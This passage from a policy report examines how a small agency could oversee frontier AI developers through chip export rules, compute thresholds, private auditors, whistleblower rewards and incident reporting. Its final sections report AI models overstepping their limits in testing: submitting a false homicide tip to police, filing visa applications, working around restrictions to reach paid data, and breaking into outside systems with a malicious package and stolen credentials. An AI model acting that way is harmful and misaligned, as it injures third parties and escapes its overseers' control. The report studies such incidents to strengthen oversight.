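The bill would also let Commerce settle for written assurances from companies or for periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, which is why nuclear inspectors sometimes arrive with only hours' notice. Written assurances would be weaker still, since a smuggler could lie.

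Congress may add the bill to its annual defence act, whose final text was due in December. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). None of this would help much with domestic developers, because the bill covers exported chips. An American company's data centres are usually easy to find, but officials need to know what the chips inside are doing.

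### What cloud providers could report

Export law doesn't let BIS stop Nvidia from selling chips to an American developer for use at home. Even if Congress created that power, the developer would still have the chips it already owned. Requiring reports from cloud providers would be milder, and so few companies rent out computing power on a large scale that a small agency could read every report.

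President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report very large training runs and their largest computing clusters. BIS proposed to collect these reports every quarter, and Commerce separately proposed that cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

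A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires some of the same checks, but for a different purpose. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms. The threshold is the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.

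The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), it will hurt Chinese companies that train models in overseas data centres. It will also give BIS's licensing staff more applications to review.

To comply, data centres will have to find out who ultimately owns their customers and how much computing power each one uses. A domestic reporting rule would need the same information, so the next year should show whether operators can supply it accurately. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

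Reports from cloud providers would have gaps. Google trains models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, which gives them a reason not to report things that could harm it. Officials could compare the reports with Nvidia's sales records and with data on electricity use, neither of which comes from the developer.

Learning what a customer is doing would be harder. A provider can see how many chips are working together and how much data passes between them without reading the data. Thousands of chips constantly exchanging data suggest that the customer is training a model, while many separate short jobs suggest that it is serving users. But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and learn from its successes, and most of that work looks like serving users. So officials would have to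 ask the developer what it was doing and check the answer.

### Why thresholds of training compute lose force

Laws often use the amount of computing power that went into a model to decide which models to cover. Engineers can estimate it before training starts:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training text

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the model's weights) on 15 trillion units of text (usually words or parts of words) takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

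That is just below the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company has to notify the Commission, so officials don't need to search for the model. California's law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. At typical efficiency, about 2,900 H100s could reach the European threshold in 100 days, and it would take about 29,000 to reach the Californian one in the same time. The 760 H100s in the November export rule would need a little over a year to reach the European threshold.

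A threshold is easy to apply, but it works only while the amount of training is a good guide to what a model can do. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this link was weakening as developers found other ways to improve their models. Three of these matter most for a small agency.

Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. Researchers have estimated that this requirement fell by roughly two-thirds a year for earlier language models. If it keeps falling by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, below even the European threshold.

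Developers also improve models after the initial training, often through many smaller training runs. California's law counts this later work, and the European law refers to cumulative training compute. Officials can therefore include it in the total, but they need records of every run, and a developer might leave some out.

The third change is that many models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and the computing power this takes is harder to include in any training total. If a model writes 10,000 words of reasoning instead of 100, it uses about 100 times as much computing power on that answer and may solve a much harder problem, but its training total stays the same. A company that can afford to run a model this way may get abilities from it that nobody saw when the model was first tested.

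Lowering the threshold would bring back some of the missing models, along with many harmless ones. At 10²⁴ operations, the law would cover anyone who could run 290 H100s for 100 days, including some universities and many start-ups. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but someone in the AI Office must first learn of the model and evaluate it.

Thresholds still catch the leading developers, because these companies combine better algorithms with ever more chips. But officials already know who those companies are. A threshold would be most useful for alerting them to unknown developers, and it becomes less useful for that as dangerous models take less computing power to train. The total computing power a company controls is a steadier measure, because it covers training, internal use and long reasoning. An agency could use it to decide which companies to question,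 which would fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating whole companies. However, a company with few chips could still download a powerful model that somebody else had trained.

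## Can outside auditors do the agency's checking?

Somebody has to check what developers say they are doing with their chips and models, but a government can leave the detailed work to private auditors and use its own staff to oversee them. This is how accountants audit American companies and private certifiers approve medical devices in Europe. The arrangement suits a small agency because the auditors are not on its payroll and can earn more than civil servants.

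A firm usually chooses and pays its auditor, so the auditor gains by being lenient. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $5 million a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the contract for five years. A critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, an expected loss of $10 million. A lenient report would have a 5 percent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor its $100 million business, so the expected loss is only $5 million.

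expected cost of a critical report = 40% × $25 million = $10 million

expected cost of a kind report = 5% × $100 million = $5 million

A lenient report costs the auditor less than a critical one. An agency could change this by repeating some of the auditor's work. If that raised the chance of exposing a lenient report to 20 percent, the report would cost the auditor an expected $20 million. The agency could instead choose the auditor itself, so that a critical report no longer put the contract at risk.

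### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits by private firms that the plants hired and paid. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

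Plants nonetheless paid about $480 on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800 to do. Many auditors were apparently making up at least some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried a different arrangement with the state's regulator. They chose 233 of 473 plants around two cities by lottery and put them under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

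The engineers also took readings at some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
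| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules therefore removed about 80 percent of the false reports. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary) about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme cases. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants. By comparison, the experiment that doubled inspections in the same state barely improved compliance.

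The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A plant can still bribe an auditor who earns a flat fee if nobody repeats the readings, and a reputation for leniency still wins clients if plants choose their auditors, even with some repeat readings. Some evidence from outside the lottery suggests that paying for accuracy helped separately in the second year. Two years is also too short to show whether plants and auditors would eventually have found ways around the new rules.

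### Accounting after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and the firm, which had about 85,000 employees, collapsed in 2002. The risk of ruin did not keep the firm honest, perhaps because the partners who handled Enron gained from keeping the client while the whole firm bore the risk.

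In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit listed companies and can fine those auditors. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least every three years. Congress also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. But companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress declined.

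Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work even when the companies they audit still pay them. For years, some governments, including China's, refused to let the US audit oversight board inspect local auditors of companies listed in the United States. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that refused inspections may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide. A 2011 study by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 law that created the board, and that these firms had tended to do poorer work than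 those that stayed.

In 2023 the board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they examined, though they deliberately look at risky ones. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, tried to cheat the inspectors. With help from people who had worked at the board, it obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and reviewed some of them again before inspectors arrived. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The auditors in Gujarat could not have done this, because they did not know which readings the engineers would repeat.

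The board was never thinly staffed. In 2025 it had roughly 900 employees, about twice as many as the AI Office, CAISI and the British institute combined. It raised its budget of about $400 million through fees on listed companies and brokers.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further and lets aircraft makers' own employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 of them. Just over 40 FAA officials oversaw their work, about as many people as the AI Office has in its safety unit.

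The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail surface at a time, from 0.6 degrees to as much as 2.5, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA had handed Boeing most of the approval work, including the safety assessment of this software. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, and the crashes killed 346 people.

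The employees who approved Boeing's designs depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents reported undue pressure. But independence alone would not have been enough, because the FAA also delegated a decision it should have kept. Its staff did not understand which part of the aircraft was both new and dangerous. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve each of these employees. It also barred the agency from delegating the approval of critical new features until its own staff had checked the assumptions behind them.

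An AI agency that relied on auditors would face the same choice about which checks to keep for itself. It could reasonably let auditors check security permissions, which change little from one model to the next. Letting them assess an ability that no previous model had would be much riskier, and officials would need enough expertise to notice such an ability.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, began filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone in 2001. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier that PIP had chosen and paid, kept approving its quality controls. The certifier visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and employees hid the evidence beforehand. French officials discovered the fraud only in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had the company's implants.

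TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants on these visits or look at PIP's purchase records. The records would probably have exposed the fraud, because the company was buying far too little of the approved silicone for the number of implants it sold. Nuclear inspectors routinely make that kind of comparison.

The certifier may also have been doing all that European law clearly required. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records unless they had reason to suspect a problem. But a French appeal court still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. A law passed in 2017 now requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. AI auditors who are allowed to see only the documents a developer prepares for them could follow their instructions and still miss a fraud.

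### Who audits frontier developers?

The best-known AI auditor is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the reasoning those models wrote before they acted.

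Small teams have found real problems. METR reports that one employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

Anthropic has gone furthest in opening its offices to outside evaluators. It gave a team from METR workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It wants evaluators to understand how a test can go wrong and to own no shares in the company they evaluate.

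Accenture would have a conflict of interest even if it owned no shares, because it has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses use Anthropic's models. Accenture is far too big to depend on one partner, but Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was also far too big to depend on one client. Congress has since banned accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

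The word "audit" can mean anything from reading a company's report to searching its servers, so outsiders need to know how thorough an audit was. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The lowest is an audit of a particular system over a limited time. The highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Today's audits are far below the highest level. METR's reviewers acknowledged in 2025 that their methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review.

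Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that there is much to audit yet. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about keeping control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, whereas the auditor in Gujarat measured a pollutant and compared it with a legal limit. Cotra would rather have outside groups investigate the risks themselves and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists could judge the investigators. This would also help with the shortage of overseers, since officials would not be the only people checking the auditors' work. But it conflicts with the developers' wish to keep their methods secret.

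### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

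The public wording was literally true but gave the wrong impression. METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but they thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but based this on what it expected from future models.

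METR's broader assessment took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and studied internal data on training, computing power and the use of AI. Most of them concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and results, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

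The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclosed that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, particularly if faster progress is itself the danger, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same explanation.

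METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it could say where Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. A few agency officials could read the full version in confidence and judge whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusion, without showing it to Anthropic's competitors.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it did accept free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. It has other funding, with about $71 million in commitments raised in six months, so it does not need Anthropic's fees. But it still needs Anthropic's permission to do the work. The company could refuse individual requests during the assessment, and could decide not to invite METR back. An auditor that fears losing access has much the same reason to be lenient as one that fears losing a contract.

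In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

METR's record counts against the idea that it has been captured. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic had not adequately supported a claim of very low risk in its February report. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the company's conclusion, but only because of other evidence. A timid auditor probably would not have published this or contradicted the company again in November. However, these reviews do not show what METR would do if a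 company threatened to end its access, or how auditors who depend on fees would behave.

Auditors also need employees who will talk to them. Such employees may have become harder to find in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of the three said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

### The White House accord and the EU's own experts

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also promised to form internal safety teams and publish a timetable for technical controls by the same date. They have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline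 for setting the standards they should audit against.

The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Companies have kept earlier promises unevenly. Using public information up to the end of 2024, researchers scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments these companies had made to the White House since 2023. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent.

The companies will hire their own auditors, so the accord keeps the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed. The White House could reduce it fairly cheaply by having the six companies pay into a common fund and having CAISI assign the auditors and repeat a sample of their tests. Random assignment would achieve less than it did in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year. If only two or three organisations can audit a frontier developer, each will soon be assigned to the same company again.

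There may not be enough qualified people either. If all six companies wanted a team the size of METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 evaluators at about the same time. In the Carnegie report on California's law, Scott Singer and colleagues also conclude that the state will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models. A rushed deadline could push companies towards general consulting firms, which have plenty of staff but much less experience testing for dangerous capabilities.

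Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. These experts must be independent of the companies that provide AI, and a developer cannot dismiss them for writing a critical report. This answers Gyges's objection about permission, though the Office can appoint them only in particular circumstances.

The EU's code of practice separately asks companies to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find anyone qualified. The AI Office could have its own experts repeat some of those evaluations, as the engineers did in Gujarat, but it would have to make sure that the experts were not checking their own work. METR, which already gives the Office technical assistance, would be an obvious candidate both to evaluate models for companies and to repeat evaluations for the Office.

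### How many officials would the auditors need?

METR's work on one question at one company took about 0.6 of a 44-week working year for one person. Suppose a full audit covers ten questions of that size each year, such as whether a model can help make a biological weapon and whether thieves could copy the model. Auditing six developers would then take between 37 and 38 people.

Suppose also that the agency repeats a fifth of this work, as in Gujarat, and assigns one official per developer to follow up on the auditors' findings. The figures for licensing and standards below are guesses.

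| Task | Officials if outsiders do the audits | Officials if the agency does them |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the audits | 0 | 37.5 |
| Repeating a fifth of the work | 7.5 | 0 |
| Licensing, assigning and paying auditors | 4 | 0 |
| Writing standards for the tests | 4 | 4 |
| Following up findings with developers | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 21.5 | 47.5 |

Outside auditors would save the agency about 26 people, a little over half of what it would otherwise need. It would still need 22, equivalent to most of CAISI's staff or about half of the AI Office's safety unit. If each audit took four times as much work, the agency would have to double its own staff to 44 to oversee the auditors, but it would need 160 to do the audits itself. Outside auditors therefore save more staff as audits become more thorough.

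An agency could save more staff by repeating fewer of an auditor's tests. If an auditor has falsified five results and officials repeat a random 20 percent of the tests, they have about a 67 percent chance of repeating at least one of the falsified ones. Repeating 5 percent would take about two officials instead of seven or eight, but the chance falls to 23 percent. The agency could partly offset this lower chance of detection by striking off any auditor it caught, provided enough other auditors remained to take over the work.

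The people who repeat the tests need the same skills as the auditors, so the agency would have to compete with audit organisations and developers to hire its seven or eight testers from a small group of experts.

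## Can reports from companies and their employees replace inspection?

An agency with few testers can also rely on a developer's staff, who see the failed tests and the arguments before a release. The law can make the company report serious incidents and publish a safety framework, which sets out how it will manage the gravest risks. It can also protect employees who speak up and give outsiders somewhere to complain.

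All of this is cheap for the agency, but it only works if somebody notices a problem and is willing to report it.

### Why a false statement is easier to punish than a dangerous model

To punish a developer for unsafe conduct, officials have to show how dangerous a model was and that a careful company would have acted differently. There is no accepted test for either, and the company employs many of the experts. Officials may need only two documents to punish a false statement. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every major model before its staff use it. If the company's register shows a model in use from 3 March and the outside test took place on 20 March, a lawyer can prove the breach without knowing anything about AI.

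A simpler case is more likely to survive in court. In the earlier example, the developer had a 10 percent chance of punishment, partly because a penalty had only a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising that to 80 percent would double the chance of punishment to 20 percent.

The European Commission has won such a case against a large technology company. When the Commission was reviewing Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook said it could not reliably match the two services' user accounts automatically. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would begin linking accounts. The Commission found that Facebook's staff had known in 2014 that matching was possible. It fined the company €110 million nine months after the announcement, whereas the fine against X took about two years.

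The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, had about 40 full-time staff working on privacy in 2019, roughly as many as the AI Office has in its safety unit. That year Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for misleading users about their control over their data. The United States had no general privacy law, so the commission relied largely on what Facebook had told users. But it could seek such a large penalty only because Facebook was already under an order from an earlier case.

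California's SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

A company can protect itself by promising less or by wording its promises vaguely. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Officials who wanted to pursue such a case would first have to argue about what the promise meant. There would be less room for dispute if the law required companies to name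 each test, its date and the result that would stop a release.

A developer could also describe a weak safety plan honestly and follow it exactly. The agency could not then punish the developer under rules against false statements.

### Who exposes fraud in large companies

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) examined alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who brought each one to light. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revealed only 6 percent, auditors and the media 14 percent each, industry-specific regulators 16 percent and employees 19 percent.

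People with an explicit duty to look for fraud exposed only 35 percent of the cases before Congress tightened the law in 2002, and slightly more than half afterwards. Industry regulators may have done better than the SEC because they understood the businesses they oversaw, which is an argument for a specialist AI agency.

The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed. In later work, the same three researchers estimated that about two-thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected. Employees may therefore be the best source of known cases and still miss most fraud.

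Employees also had good reasons to keep quiet. In 82 percent of cases with a named employee, the person reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their responsibilities changed. Business Ethics (2010) quoted the researchers' conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing".

The main exception was fraud against the government. American law lets a person who exposes it sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14 percent in industries where such suits were not available. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the rewards led to more frivolous suits.

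### Paying for tips

In 2010 Congress told the SEC to pay people whose information leads to a successful case. If the penalties exceed $1 million, a whistleblower who voluntarily provided original information can receive between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion. The awards come from violators' penalties, so they don't reduce the agency's budget for investigators.

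Philip Berger and Heemin Lee studied in 2022 whether the programme deterred accounting fraud. Some companies already faced a similar threat because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, so the federal programme made less difference to them. Berger and Lee estimated that it reduced the likelihood of fraud at the other companies by 12 to 22 percent.

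Jaron Wilde found in 2017 that companies accused by employees later had fewer accounting irregularities than similar companies. In 2018, Wilde and three colleagues found that cases involving whistleblowers ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences, perhaps partly because employees are more willing to risk reporting serious fraud.

California, New York and the EU offer no such rewards for reports about AI, and a share of the fine would not always make up for the risk of reporting. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year and thinks reporting a breach carries a 50 percent chance of two years without work, an expected loss of $1 million. Thirty percent of California's maximum fine for one violation would be only $300,000. The same share of the largest fine the EU could impose on Anthropic would be about $600 million, so a much smaller share would be enough. Many researchers also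 own stock in their employer, which could lose value if the company were punished.

The SEC's programme could already reward an employee who reported that an AI company had misled investors about its safety work. But the SEC would be looking for deception of investors, so it would not pursue a dangerous decision that the company had disclosed accurately.

### The warnings about Bernard Madoff

The SEC also failed to make use of a whistleblower's warning about Bernard Madoff, a New York money manager who reported steady profits in almost every market. In 2000 Harry Markopolos, who worked for an investment firm in Boston, told the agency that Madoff was probably a fraud. Markopolos had tried to reproduce the profits and concluded that the strategy Madoff described could not have produced them. There were not enough options on the market for Madoff to have made the trades he claimed.

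Markopolos wrote again in 2001 and in 2005, when he sent a memo listing about 30 warning signs. Others complained too, and the SEC's inspector general later counted six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008, along with two investigations and three examinations. Madoff, whose clients thought they had about $65 billion, was paying old investors with new investors' money. The fraud ended only when he confessed to his sons in December 2008.

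The SEC's staff never confirmed with an independent party in any of these inquiries that the trades had taken place. Examiners drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data but never sent it, because they thought the reply would take too long to review. Two SEC offices examined Madoff's firm at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the central securities depository. He expected them to call and discover that the account held almost nothing, but they didn't follow up.

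The SEC had more than 3,000 employees, so it could have spared someone to make the call. Many of the staff on the case had little experience with this kind of fraud and spent their time on other questions, such as whether Madoff had registered correctly. After the scandal, the agency set up a central system for tips and an office to sort them.

Suppose an employee tells an AI agency that a developer made a model look safer by leaving out its worst test runs. The official handling the tip should ask the cloud provider how many runs there were and compare that number with the developer's. An inexperienced official might ask only the developer and close the file after a plausible explanation, so the agency should write down this procedure before the first tip arrives.

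Sorting tips also takes time. The SEC received nearly 25,000 in its 2024 fiscal year, although two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI agency might receive 1,000 a year. If officials spent half a day on each tip and another three weeks on each of the most promising 5 percent, they would need 1,250 working days, the work of five to six people.

### What developers must report, and which staff the law protects

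California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services. These include harm from a catastrophic risk, and injuries or deaths caused by stolen model weights or by a model that escapes control. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

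| | When a developer must report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovering the incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
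| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU's AI Act requires only that developers report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets the deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. Illinois has a framework similar to California's. Ziosi and colleagues say the choice of how to sort incident reports will help determine how well California's law works.

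SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. SB 53 may not protect a software engineer who discovers a problem by chance. An older California law protects employees generally, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe to be illegal, and a dangerous AI experiment may be legal.

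New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that cover more kinds of worker. New York's includes former employees and contractors. The EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others, but it works through the laws of member countries, so it would probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco.

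Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Whistleblowers can remain anonymous, but anonymity is harder to keep when only a few people at a company knew about the problem.

The largest developers have published frameworks, so anyone can compare their promises with what they later disclose. But California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its first annual summary of them, due from January 2027, will give only anonymous totals. Until then, most of what the public knows about incidents comes from disclosures that companies chose to make.

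### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. The model filled in the tip form and wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

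Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, as TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder* reports. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police didn't know about the tip until the company told them on 7 October. The site had marked the message as spam, and nobody had investigated it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

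Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the nine days, because it runs from when the company discovers an incident. California's 15-day limit would have allowed that delay, and a spam message that hurt nobody was probably not a critical safety incident. To shorten the 72 days, a law would have to require developers to monitor their models and search the logs within a set time.

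The tip was one of several model actions that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had also used a software flaw to run commands on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It didn't name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement.

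A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, that a test model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public website, and that the department had processed none of them. The White House's AI task force responded that reporting such incidents immediately was "not optional" for companies. Its statement set no penalty and did not define an incident, though a company with millions of logs will need to know which ones count. Days earlier, Geller (2026) had reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the government's own cybersecurity agency was not part of the project.

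### What Anthropic's searches missed

The more serious break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July show how much a regulator depends on the company to look for incidents. In one, a model uploaded a malicious software package that was installed on 15 real systems, and it obtained a security company's credentials. Fortune reported that, according to Anthropic, none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions. The victims therefore could not have reported them through a complaint tool.

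Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, and found three break-ins. The scan missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. The company came across these in August while preparing files for METR, and found in them a fourth break-in, which had happened that January. Anthropic disclosed it in September, about eight months after the event, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

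The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other case as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 87 working years to read the flagged transcripts and more than 4,500 to read all 481 million. An agency of this size could not do the search by hand, so it has to rely on the company's software or use similar software of its own.

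Officials could still test the search by having the company hide a few hundred invented break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the software found. Anthropic's second search found the same four incidents again, but that is weaker evidence that the search works, because the company already knew what those incidents looked like. METR's request for files had prompted the discovery of the fourth, which suggests that companies look harder when an outsider is about to look too.

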